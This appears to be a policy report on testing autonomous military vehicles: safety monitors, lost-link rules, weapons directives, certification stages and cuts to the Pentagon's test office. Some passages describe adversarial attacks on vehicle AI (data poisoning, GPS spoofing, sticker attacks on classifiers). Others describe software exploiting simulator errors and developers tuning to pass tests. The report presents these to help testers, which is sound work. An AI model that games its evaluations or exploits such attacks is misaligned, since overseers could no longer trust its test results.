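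In the physical trials, each planner drove a full-size buggy 24 times at 4 to 5.5 m/s with a safety driver aboard. The new planner completed every run. The older one failed once, when the buggy slid left after a rough ridge and headed for trees until the driver took over. The difference could easily be due to chance, and 24 successes in 24 runs are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 12 per cent. The researchers also repeated or discarded any trial in which they decided the driver had taken over too early. This is reasonable when comparing planners, but an army should count those takeovers in its safety record.

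The simulations are good evidence that the energy limit is the better rule, while the physical trials mainly show that it can run on a real vehicle. In both, the buggy kept a constant speed and the planner could only steer. A monitor on a military truck should also be able to slow the truck down.

Runtime assurance is less effective at protecting the soldier in the grass than at preventing rollovers, because a collision monitor has to detect the soldier, while a rollover monitor works from the shape of the ground and the vehicle's motion. If the collision monitor uses the same lidar as the driving software, the grass may hide the soldier from both. The monitor can still treat hidden ground as an obstacle, as the RACER buggy's planner does, but the truck would then move very slowly in long grass.

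### Stopping under fire

A robotaxi that cannot interpret its surroundings can usually stop, and many safety monitors rely on stopping too. But in an ambush, a stopped truck may trap the crewed vehicles behind it. Suppose a truck detects a shape that might be a soldier on the ground, whom it would kill by driving on. Suppose also that stopping would raise the risk of death by one percentage point for each of four people behind it, adding 0.04 expected deaths in total. Stopping would then save lives on average if the chance that the shape is a person exceeds 4 per cent.

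A truck's sensors cannot measure how dangerous it is to stop, so a commander has to decide in advance when the truck may keep going instead. Engineers have to assess this combat setting as a separate mode with its own hazards, such as a truck returning to base with the setting still on.

The people around military vehicles are also harder to detect than most pedestrians. A soldier lying down is perhaps 30 cm high. At 12.3 m, the stopping distance from 10 m/s calculated earlier, that soldier fills about 1.4 degrees of the lidar's view, compared with about 8 degrees for someone standing, and may be completely hidden by grass. A soldier who breaks cover 10 m from the track and runs towards it at 5 m/s reaches it in two seconds, during which a truck moving at 10 m/s travels 20 m. Camouflage is a more difficult problem, because software that has learned to push through bushes may mistake a camouflaged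 soldier for a bush and try to drive through them.

Trucks could use radio tags to locate friendly soldiers, but the tags would not protect civilians, and an enemy might detect the signals. Armed vehicles also raise the separate problem of weapon safety.

### Safety during trials

Trials expose people to the vehicle before anyone knows how safe it is. Before soldiers use a new system in a test, the US Army's test command issues a safety release that lists the system's known hazards and any restrictions. *MIL-STD-882E* also ties the risk of each event to a specific version of the hardware and software. If engineers install new driving software after officials have accepted the risk of a trial, that acceptance does not cover the new version.

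Testers also need a way to stop the vehicle that does not depend on its driving software. In a common design, the vehicle receives a continuous radio signal and halts if the signal disappears, so a radio failure during a test stops the vehicle. But an enemy could halt a convoy in combat by jamming the signal, so the army needs a different rule for how fielded vehicles respond to a lost signal, and has to test that rule too.

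Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles* reports that a safety observer followed every vehicle during tests at Fort Hood. An official involved said the Army needed to move away from this practice before fielding the vehicles. An observer who stops a vehicle in time prevents an accident that would otherwise have counted against it. A trial with observers and no injuries is therefore weak evidence that the same vehicles would be safe without observers.

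One of the best-documented accidents happened at DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars at a disused air base in California. MIT's car was overtaking Cornell's, which had been stopping and starting, when the two collided at low speed, injuring nobody. The teams investigated together using both cars' logs and found that the software had trouble recognising slow-moving vehicles, did not predict what the other car would do, and gave too much weight to staying in lane compared with keeping its distance. No broken part explained the collision, so it is the kind of accident STPA is meant to uncover.

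Off-road trials have also damaged vehicles, including RACER buggies that ran into ditches. An accident like that might kill a safety driver if one were on board.

### British rules and civilian standards

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets Britain's rules for military AI. They cover robotic and autonomous systems, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024) lists the principles as human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The principles have to suit office software as well as trucks, so they are too general to specify the details of a vehicle test, such as how many dummies to hide in the grass.

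The British military's approach to safety relies more on the safety case, an assurance case about safety, than *MIL-STD-882E* does. In a notice on AI, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) requires an aircraft's safety case to include the risks from AI and the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them. The authority says it cannot yet prescribe solutions to some of the problems unless the design of the wider system limits them. The notice does not cover land vehicles, but the same approach would suit a truck, with a monitor or a speed limit to contain the effects of a neural network's errors.

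Military trucks also use public roads, where civilians expect them to be as safe as other traffic. American federal vehicle safety standards exempt vehicles built for the armed forces to military specifications, so the army has to make much of the safety argument itself. Three civilian standards can help:

- ISO 26262 deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It would apply if a damaged cable cut off the lidar data and the truck hit the soldier.
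- ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is faulty but the system's abilities fall short. It would apply if the lidar worked perfectly and registered only grass.
- UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should cover. It does not set a pass mark for safety performance.

The civilian standard ISO 26262 rates hazards partly by whether a driver could avoid the harm, so engineers have to rethink that rating when nobody is aboard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) says the military standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, offers little guidance on which remedies suit which level of risk, and explains how engineers can still use ISO 26262 to provide that guidance.

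ISO 21448 is probably the standard that best fits the case of the soldier in the grass, because much of the work under it is finding unsafe situations that nobody has thought of yet. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) describes researchers applying it to civilian truck platoons, in which trucks follow one another closely under partly automatic control. They identified a cyber-attack on a following truck's communications as one hazard. Little information about the trucks was public, so the researchers had to assume some of the specifications. One researcher said the company assembling the system would still need real-world tests to find unknown dangers. For a military convoy, those tests would have to include people who are hiding.

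## What changes when an enemy attacks the vehicle or the vehicle is armed?

An enemy chooses conditions in order to make the vehicle fail, which nobody does in peacetime. An attack that works against one vehicle will probably work against every other vehicle with the same software. If the vehicle is armed, a mistake can also kill people who were never in its path.

### One weakness, sixty trucks

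The share of trips that fail is an average over all the conditions that the truck meets:

$$F = \sum_c p_c f_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of trips on which condition $c$ is the main difficulty, and $f_c$ is the chance that such a trip fails. Suppose a truck's software always stops for a pale sheet lying across the track, and sheets turn up by chance on one trip in 200. They cause only 0.5 per cent of trips to fail, so engineers may reasonably fix something else first. An enemy who learns of the weakness can lay a sheet on every route, which raises $p_c$ from 0.005 to 1. Every trip then fails, even though the testers measured $f_c$ correctly.

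Attacks also make vehicles fail at the same time. Suppose each of a company's 60 trucks has a 2 per cent chance of stopping each day. The table compares three explanations for that 2 per cent.

| Cause of the stops | Average number of trucks stopped per day | Chance that all 60 stop together at least once in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Each truck fails independently | 1.2 | practically zero |
| A tenth of the risk is shared by all trucks | 1.2 | 6% |
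| All of the risk is shared | 1.2 | 45% |

Testing one truck would give the same 2 per cent risk however much of that risk the trucks shared. If they shared a tenth of it, there would be a 94 per cent chance that the trucks would never all stop together during a 30-day trial of the whole company. In war, they would probably all stop during an attack, because the enemy would choose the day.

Russian units had this kind of shared failure when they lost access to Starlink. An army can reduce the danger by running different software on different trucks, but it then has to test each version separately. Even different programs may share a weakness if they were trained on the same pictures.

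### Threats, and how to test for them

| Threat | Likely effect | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | The vehicle loses its link or its satellite position | Cut the signals without warning and measure how far the position estimate drifts |
| False satellite signals | The position estimate shifts while everything appears normal | Feed in false signals by cable or in a shielded chamber |
| Decoys and obstacles | The vehicle stops, or takes a route the enemy has prepared | Let an opposing team build its own |
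| Blinded sensors | Smoke, dust, mud or bright light hides the ground | Obscure one sensor, then several |
| Intrusion into software | Someone else sends commands or alters the programs | Have specialists attack each new version |
| Poisoned training data | The software has a hidden fault before it first drives | Trace where the data came from and test with data the developer has never had |
| Capture | The enemy studies the vehicle at leisure | Give an opposing team a vehicle and see what it can extract |

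Live-fire testing, in Pentagon usage, examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal its weapons are. The US Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires these tests to include poisoned data, attempts to deceive the software and attempts to extract information from it. Testers must also keep an independent set of data that the developers never receive.

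The manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, because the test procedures are not mature. This is a large gap because some experimental off-road software uses reinforcement learning, and one ground robot described earlier could not plan without querying a language model.

Few results of attacks on military ground vehicles are public, and the clearest published demonstrations come from civilian research. In 2012, Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin sent false satellite signals to a hovering drone helicopter. The autopilot detected a climb that had not happened and descended until a safety pilot took over. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues reported that black and white stickers on a stop sign made an image classifier misread it in about 85 per cent of video frames from a moving car.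 They designed the stickers with full knowledge of the classifier, which an enemy might get by capturing a vehicle. Both experiments show that such attacks are possible, but neither measured how often a truck driving through a forest would fail under attack.

The attack on the drone would have less effect on a vehicle that doesn't rely on satellites. Inside GNSS's *DARPA’s RACER Autonomy Stack Shows Ground Vehicles Can Navigate Without GPS* describes one example, RACER's software. The vehicle's cameras and lidar would still be vulnerable to decoys, smoke and dust.

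Reports on these tests would be more useful if they gave the time an opposing team took to stop a vehicle, the equipment it used and how much it knew beforehand, instead of miles between failures, which is a poor measure here. If a team with a captured vehicle needed three weeks to find a weakness, commanders would have a rough idea of how soon they might need new software. If the team found nothing, that would only rule out the methods it had tried.

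### What should a vehicle do when it loses the link?

A vehicle that loses its link to its operator can stop, turn back or carry on. Stopping is usually the safest choice on a test range, but in war it would let an enemy halt every vehicle within range of a jammer. No operator could remotely restart a vehicle that halted there.

Turning back takes the vehicle over ground it has just crossed, usually towards a working link. But a vehicle that turns back with a load of ammunition has failed its mission, and anyone watching may learn which unit sent it.

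Carrying on through jamming makes sense if the software can finish the trip without help. At 5 m/s, a vehicle crosses a 2 km jammed stretch in less than seven minutes. The danger is that the situation may have changed since the last message. The unit waiting for the supplies may have withdrawn, or friendly soldiers may have moved onto the route.

The best rule for a lost signal therefore depends on the load and the mission. A robot bringing back a casualty should probably keep going. A supply robot might wait for a minute in case a hill has blocked the signal, then drive on for a limited distance and stop under cover. Combined rules can fail in new ways, though. If a vehicle turns back whenever it loses the signal and resumes whenever the signal returns, it could drive back and forth at the edge of the jammed area until its battery runs out.

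A bench test can confirm that the vehicle follows its rule for a lost link, but finding out whether the rule is a good one requires mission tests. Testers should cut the link at moments the unit doesn't expect, then count deliveries, lost vehicles and soldiers sent out to recover them. If one rule succeeds on 70 per cent of missions and another on 50 per cent, testers need about 93 missions under each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Simulation could first reduce the number of rules to compare.

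For an armed vehicle, the army also has to decide what the weapon may do if the vehicle loses communications. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) said that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not attack targets after losing communications unless an operator had already selected them. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but its definitions have a similar effect, because a weapon meant to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials.

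### Driving is separate from choosing targets

Driving and shooting are separate functions, so good results in driving tests are no evidence that a vehicle can tell an enemy soldier from a farmer.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers armed vehicles, including remotely operated ones, but not unarmed vehicles. A weapon that can choose and attack its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and prioritise targets and time the shot, but an operator must select the individual target or specific group. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not.

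The directive's definition of failure includes jamming, false signals, decoys and other enemy action. A programme therefore can't exclude a wrong shot from its record because the enemy caused it. Whichever procurement route a programme takes, the directive requires:

- realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use practicable countermeasures;
- evidence that the weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise breaks off or asks the operator;
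- new tests after software changes, to check that critical safety features still work;
- for software that uses AI, tests of whether engineers can reprogram it quickly.

Commanders and operators must also be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 text neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The same is true of the 2023 text.

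Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures requires another review. The directive gives no measure of "substantial", so it is unclear how much retraining would require a new review.

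A weapon that defends an uncrewed vehicle is exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects and engages only equipment, not people. A driverless truck could therefore carry a gun that shoots down drones by itself. The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that an official later declined to say whether any had. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of acting autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how soldiers use them. New orders could remove the human decision from such a weapon without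 changing its software, so testers should examine the autonomous mode even if nobody plans to use it.

### Has the directive changed in 2026?

In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available, though the Pentagon may have finished a new one privately.

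The requirement for human judgement was already in doubt. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says only that the order implied the department would reassess earlier restraints.

In a June letter about the planned revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how the department would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, compressed testing or restricted operators' judgement. Compressed testing would be a particular problem for ground vehicles because, in tests against an adaptive opponent, the opposing team needs time to study the vehicle and the developers need time to respond.

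### Trials with weapons

The most detailed recent trial took place at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, with four vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes how one vehicle, guided by satellite images, climbed a hill while the others waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two more vehicles moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike then hit a target about 300 yards (270 m) away.

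The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves but could not fire until a person gave the order, according to 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, published in November, also reports that an operator had to approve any engagement. This arrangement fits the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

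The experiment shows that one operator can direct several vehicles and keep control of the weapon, at least in a prepared scenario. It provides little evidence about target recognition, because one successful detection can't show how often the software would flag a tractor or miss a hidden soldier. Jamming and decoys don't appear in the published accounts. DARPA planned another test in December to collect soldiers' comments.

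Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, reports that two Gereon robots acted as forward scouts in a British exercise in Kenya. They were linked directly to the Army's digital targeting network for the first time, and the network also connected to HX-2 attack drones. The tenfold gain is in the speed of the targeting cycle, not its accuracy. A faster cycle helps against a target that is about to move, but it may leave people less time to notice that a robot has identified the wrong thing.

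Other vehicles deliver explosives without choosing targets. Military Aerospace's *Overland AI demonstrates autonomous maneuver and battlefield networking in joint military exercise* describes a self-driving vehicle that laid XM204 munitions, which attack enemy vehicles, to form a defensive barrier. A position error that would only delay a supply truck could put such munitions on a road that friendly troops are about to use, so testers need to check where each munition ends up as well as whether the vehicle completes its route.

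### Can testing put a limit on unintended engagements?

The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It requires programmes to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels", but doesn't set a number.

Supporters of testing can argue that the risk is measurable if the task is narrow enough. An army might allow a weapon to fire only at drones, only above a certain height and only for ten minutes after a soldier activates it. Testers could then present it with thousands of birds, friendly drones and other things it must not shoot. About 3,000 independent encounters without a wrong shot would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fires wrongly in fewer than one encounter in 1,000.

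That limit is still far too high for a weapon that operates among people. If a vehicle encountered 100 civilians a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean a wrong shot every ten days. An operator who rejected 99 per cent of the wrong targets would reduce this to one every 1,000 days, but a fleet of 60 vehicles would still average one about every 17 days. The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, but a good decoy may deceive both.

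The more basic objection is that the 3,000 encounters represent future ones only if nobody changes the conditions. An enemy can put decoys among civilians, imitate friendly markings or wait for weather in which the sensors work badly. Adding more encounters of the old kind would not measure the risk from a trick the testers had not thought of.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said during a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of the company's models that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such weapons. Amodei's judgement is about frontier systems, so it has less bearing on a small program that only recognises drones.

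The sceptics are probably right about weapons that choose human targets among civilians, because people will behave, and enemies will deceive, in ways that testers have not tried. Testing is more convincing for a defensive gun with a few kinds of target and little else in its field of fire. Even then, an army should limit the damage from an error that the tests missed. If each of 12 vehicles could fire only once before a soldier had to authorise it again, an error shared by all 12 could cause at most 12 wrong shots before a soldier had to decide whether to allow more.

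## Who decides that a vehicle is ready for full-scale use, and on what evidence?

Several officials decide in stages whether an American military vehicle is ready for full-scale use, and each decision rests on different evidence. By the later stages, the army has often spent so much and promised so many deliveries that it is difficult to cancel the vehicle.

### From prototype to ordinary unit

The table shows the usual sequence of steps for a US Army ground vehicle, though the steps often overlap. For example, the Army may order the first production trucks before it has finished testing them or approved them for issue.

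| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence due |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype agreement | Programme office and its contracting officials | The company's proposal, sometimes with a demonstration |
| End of developmental testing | Programme manager, advised by government testers | Results against the specification, known faults and reliability growth |
| Safety release for soldiers | Army Test and Evaluation Command | Known hazards and the restrictions that limit them |
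| Operational test or assessment | Army Test and Evaluation Command | Performance with soldiers in realistic missions |
| Materiel release | The Army's release authority | Proof that the vehicle is safe and suitable, and that units will have parts, manuals and training |
| Production decision | Milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme may proceed | Test reports, cost and the factory's readiness |
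| Fielding to a unit | Army headquarters, with the programme office | Trained operators, mechanics and spare parts in place |
| Retesting after fielding | Programme manager, with the testers | Failure records, software changes and new threats |

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, also approves the operational test plans of programmes on its oversight list and reports independently on the results.

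The Department of Defense's instruction on operational testing, in force since December 2024, requires a test vehicle that represents the version units will receive. Trained soldiers must operate it in realistic terrain and weather and against realistic enemy threats. Testers can save time by counting data from earlier tests and exercises, but they must first check whether later changes to the hardware or software have made those data obsolete. For a truck whose software changes every 90 days, most of the earlier driving data could be unusable.

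A bad test report doesn't automatically stop production, because under the instruction the deciding official need only consider it. Federal law is stricter for the largest programmes, which cannot enter full production before completing an initial operational test. The developer's staff may take part in that test only in the ways they would in combat. Most ground robot programmes are probably too small to fall under this law.

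The Infantry Last Tactical Mile programme, which seeks small vehicles to take supplies forward and bring casualties back, is now going through the sequence. Breaking Defense's *Army awards 6 companies prototype contracts for last tactical mile program* reports that six companies will each deliver four prototypes. After a series of demonstrations, an Army unit will assess the vehicles in early 2027, and its feedback will inform the production decision.

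If each company's four vehicles drove 20 miles a day for 30 days, they would cover 2,400 miles in total. Vehicles that failed every 50 miles on average would have about 48 failures, and vehicles that failed every 100 miles would have about 24, a large enough difference to rank the two companies with some confidence. But even if a company's vehicles had no failures, the test would show, at 80 per cent confidence, only that they averaged at least 1,490 miles between failures, which is not enough to show that they were as reliable as an ordinary army truck.

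### How faster routes shorten the sequence

The Army can issue a vehicle before it has all the evidence. A conditional materiel release lets units use a vehicle, usually under restrictions, while the programme corrects known shortcomings. An urgent release gets equipment quickly to a commander who has asked for it and accepts the risk.

A prototype agreement can also lead directly to a production contract with the same company if companies competed for the prototype work and the winner completed it successfully. Success depends largely on what the agreement required, so a demonstration may be enough if that is what it specified.

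Programmes on the Pentagon's middle-tier route, described earlier, fall outside DOT&E's formal legal mandate, according to Military Times. DOT&E staff told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the services could use the route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests (GAO (2026)). This concern is not evidence that any service has done so. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee such programmes.

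The route leaves little time for repeated corrections, which many programmes will probably need. SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a simulation company's summary of a separate audit, reports that 18 of 40 rapid-prototyping efforts begun between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology.

### The Pentagon's manual for testing AI

The most specific American rules for the operational testing of self-driving vehicles are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). It separates the data for an AI model into four sets:

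- Training data, from which the model learns.
- Validation data, which developers use to tune it.
- Test data, which developers and testers share to check the finished model.
- Independent test data, which developers never receive and which must include conditions absent from the other sets.

If developers had the independent data, they could tune the software to pass. Even without it, they can gain an unfair advantage by trying repeatedly. If a company submits five versions that each just miss the requirement to a test at 80 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one passes is 67 per cent. The manual lists expanding the independent data over time as an option, which would help if testers added enough new data between attempts.

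Because recorded data cannot respond to the vehicle's steering, testers also need withheld routes, like the hidden courses that DARPA used in RACER.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the soldier and the machine together. Testers must measure how well users can predict what the vehicle will do, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. For a convoy, testers could make one of nine trucks drift off its path without warning the supervisor, since a trial in which every truck worked correctly would not show how quickly the supervisor notices a fault. If the supervisor took ten seconds to notice, a truck moving at 5 m/s would travel 50 m in that time.

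Test plans must state when and how often engineers will retrain a model, including during the test, and which checks will follow each change. According to the manual, training twice on the same data can produce different models. Approving a training method therefore cannot replace testing the model it produces. However, the manual sets no minimum distance for retesting, so a programme could test the new version over 100 miles and still comply.

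DOT&E has promised to overhaul its manuals, but in July 2026 the renamed Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the 2024 text, unamended. No replacement appears to have become public since.

### Models the manual leaves out

The manual doesn't cover reinforcement learning or generative AI. A vehicle that uses them still needs an operational test under the general instruction, but its testers have no agreed procedures for the AI itself. A programme manager could follow the manual voluntarily or argue that it doesn't apply.

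The four data sets are poorly suited to reinforcement learning, because such software usually learns in a simulator and there may be no fixed collection of labelled images to divide. Testers would instead have to withhold whole situations, such as an unfamiliar slope with unfamiliar soil. They would also need to check whether the software had learned to exploit an error in the simulator, for example by taking corners faster than real mud would allow.

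A language model that turns orders into routes is hard to test because it may produce different routes when the same order is reworded or even repeated exactly. One correct route is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may also change it after the test.

Most vehicles combine several kinds of software, so it is often unclear how much of a vehicle the exclusion affects. A truck might recognise obstacles with a network trained on labelled images, which the manual covers, and steer with one trained by reinforcement learning, which it excludes. Until there are rules for the excluded models, an army would be wise to use them only where a separately tested planner or safety monitor can reject their outputs.

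### Approving one task at a time

Task-based certification approves a vehicle for one task and one set of conditions at a time, rather than for everything at once. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends dividing a mission into smaller tasks, testing each in realistic scenarios against measurable standards, and withholding approval for any task where trust in the vehicle is still too low. Units can then use the vehicle for the approved tasks while engineers improve its performance on the rest.

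The guidebook gives no worked example for a truck. The scheme below is one possibility, with thresholds chosen for illustration. Testers gather the evidence for each stage beforehand, on closed routes or with a driver aboard.

| Stage | What the truck may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a crewed truck by day on dry, closed gravel roads, with a driver in every cab | 300 encounters with dummies on the road and no misses |
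| 2 | Follow on the same roads with an empty cab, while other people stay off them | 3,000 encounters and no misses; no more than 10 interventions in 1,370 miles |
| 3 | Follow at night, in mud and without satellite navigation | No more than 3 mission failures in 13,240 miles under those conditions |
| 4 | Supply an ordinary unit on varied routes, without the company's engineers | 29 convoys of nine followers against an opposing team, of which no more than one delivers fewer than eight loads |

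If the encounters are independent, meeting the first two thresholds would show with 95 per cent confidence that the software misses fewer than one person in 100 and fewer than one in 1,000, respectively. Meeting the other three would show with 80 per cent confidence that the average distance between interventions is at least 100 miles, that the average distance between mission failures is at least 2,400 miles, and that at least nine convoys in ten deliver eight loads or more.

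A truck that only just met the stage 3 requirement might well fail stage 4. If each convoy drove 100 miles and the enemy caused no losses, the truck would have about a 57 per cent chance of passing. That is a good reason to keep improving the truck while it works at the lower stages.

Ten trucks each driving 100 miles a day would complete the miles for stages 2 and 3 in about 15 days. The convoys would take another 29 days at one convoy a day, and the dummy tests 33 days at 100 tests a day. The whole programme would therefore take about 11 weeks, plus time for repairs, bad weather and corrections.

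Staged approval also has drawbacks. The guidebook warns that realistic scenarios and good measures take time and money to develop. Approving every combination of conditions separately would be impractical, since five conditions at three levels each would need 243 approvals. Each stage therefore has to group conditions, so some combinations go untested. The greatest practical danger is probably that a commander short of drivers sends a stage 2 truck out at night. The software could block the truck from driving outside its approved conditions, but the commander might need to override this in an emergency.

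### Watching the vehicles after fielding

The manual requires programmes to keep monitoring a vehicle after units receive it, and to decide in advance what will trigger another test. It also requires test organisations to support alerts, automatic shutdowns and a way to return to an earlier software version.

Monitoring should cover data drift, which happens when the conditions a vehicle meets no longer match those in its training data. A truck trained on data from a Texan summer may perform worse in a German winter even though nobody has changed its software. Engineers could detect the drift before the truck starts to fail by tracking how often its lidar returns patterns unlike those in the training data.

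Once a whole unit has the vehicle, counting failures can also reveal a drop in reliability quickly. If 41 trucks each drove 50 miles a day, they would cover 14,350 miles a week. At the required average of 2,400 miles between mission failures, they would have about six failures a week. The Army could order a retest after any week with 12 or more. If failures were independent, trucks that just met the requirement would trigger an unnecessary retest about once a year. If a software update doubled the failure rate, the chance of triggering a retest would be 54 per cent in the first week and 79 per cent within two weeks.

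This works only if soldiers report every failure, and busy units often have little reason to. Returning to an earlier version can also be dangerous in war, because it brings back any weakness the update removed.

### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, argued after the 2025 cuts that programme managers and manufacturers might not tell an official whether they had tested properly (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

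The reorganisation of May 2025 cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30, left it with one senior executive and ended contractor support within seven days. Military Times reports that staffing had risen to 45 by September. The office closed a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies, and its staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Both gaps matter for autonomous vehicles, which depend on new software and have to survive jamming.

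DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that fewer staff "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

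In its annual report of March 2026, DOT&E rated the testing of 16 out of 26 systems as fully adequate, about the same share as in the previous nine years. Some testing was inadequate because systems were fielded early without an operational test, or because the versions tested differed from the ones units received. DOT&E judged 4 of 11 systems operationally effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. Ten of its 28 system evaluations lacked enough data for a full judgement. The report covers a fiscal year that was mostly over when the large cuts took effect, so it offers little evidence of their consequences.

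None of the report's programme chapters covers an uncrewed ground vehicle. Some such vehicles may still be on the oversight list, but the public has no independent evaluation from that year of any of them.

Reports like this one are now harder to find, because by the end of July 2026 the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Warren's office. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes demands from members of Congress for an explanation. The stated reason for the removal was that adversaries could use AI to exploit the data, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. The risk is real, since a list of weaknesses is useful to an enemy, but the law already lets the office keep sensitive findings in a classified version. The watchdog group POGO (2026) has archived copies of the reports.

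### Does slow testing cost more lives than skipped testing?

The cuts preceded a wider reform meant to deliver weapons faster. Explaining the reform, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In November 2025, he announced that "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials who oversee groups of programmes. In January 2026, the Pentagon also replaced its process for setting joint requirements (DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*).

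There is a sound argument behind that sentence. If driverless trucks save lives, soldiers die while the trucks wait for approval. But a truck with an undiscovered fault can also kill. Let $a$ be the number of deaths a working vehicle would prevent each month, $d$ the months that testing adds, $q$ the chance of a serious fault that the test would reveal, and $H$ the deaths that fault would cause before the army discovered it in service. If a faulty vehicle saves nobody, testing first saves lives on average when

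$$qH > (1-q)\,a\,d$$

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a fault. In a war where the vehicle would save five people a month, a six-month test is worthwhile only if the fault would kill more than 120 people, and a two-week test if it would kill more than ten. In peacetime, when the vehicle might save one person every ten months, even the six-month test is worthwhile if the fault would kill three. The same test can therefore be right in peacetime but wrong in a major war. A short test that catches the most frequent faults is much easier to justify in both cases.

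Changes of programme and supplier seem to have delayed American supply trucks more than testing did. The tests took eleven weeks of driving, while a decade has passed since the Army wrote its first requirements for the trucks. This weakens the argument for speed, which also depends on testing being the cause of the delay.

Better organisation could provide much of the remaining time saving. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the think tank CNAS, recommends that programme offices talk to testers and operators from the start, and that contracts require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI. It also recommends shared, validated simulation tools, so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. It suggests adapting test-safety rules to vehicles with nobody aboard. That could save time on an empty range, although people near the vehicle would need as much protection as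 before.

GAO reached similar conclusions about testing in December 2025, when it found that the policies for the Pentagon's main purchasing routes mostly did not require programs to involve testers early and test in repeated rounds. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Warren's office reports that the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August 2026. Involving testers early also requires enough testers, so the staff cuts hinder the kind of reform most likely to speed up testing without weakening it.

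### Approval in Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approves a new model by codifying it, which means giving it an official stock number and permission for military use. The state can then buy it in quantity. The ministry doesn't appear to publish a reliability figure that a model must reach. Much of the testing happens after approval, when units find out how well the robots work by using them.

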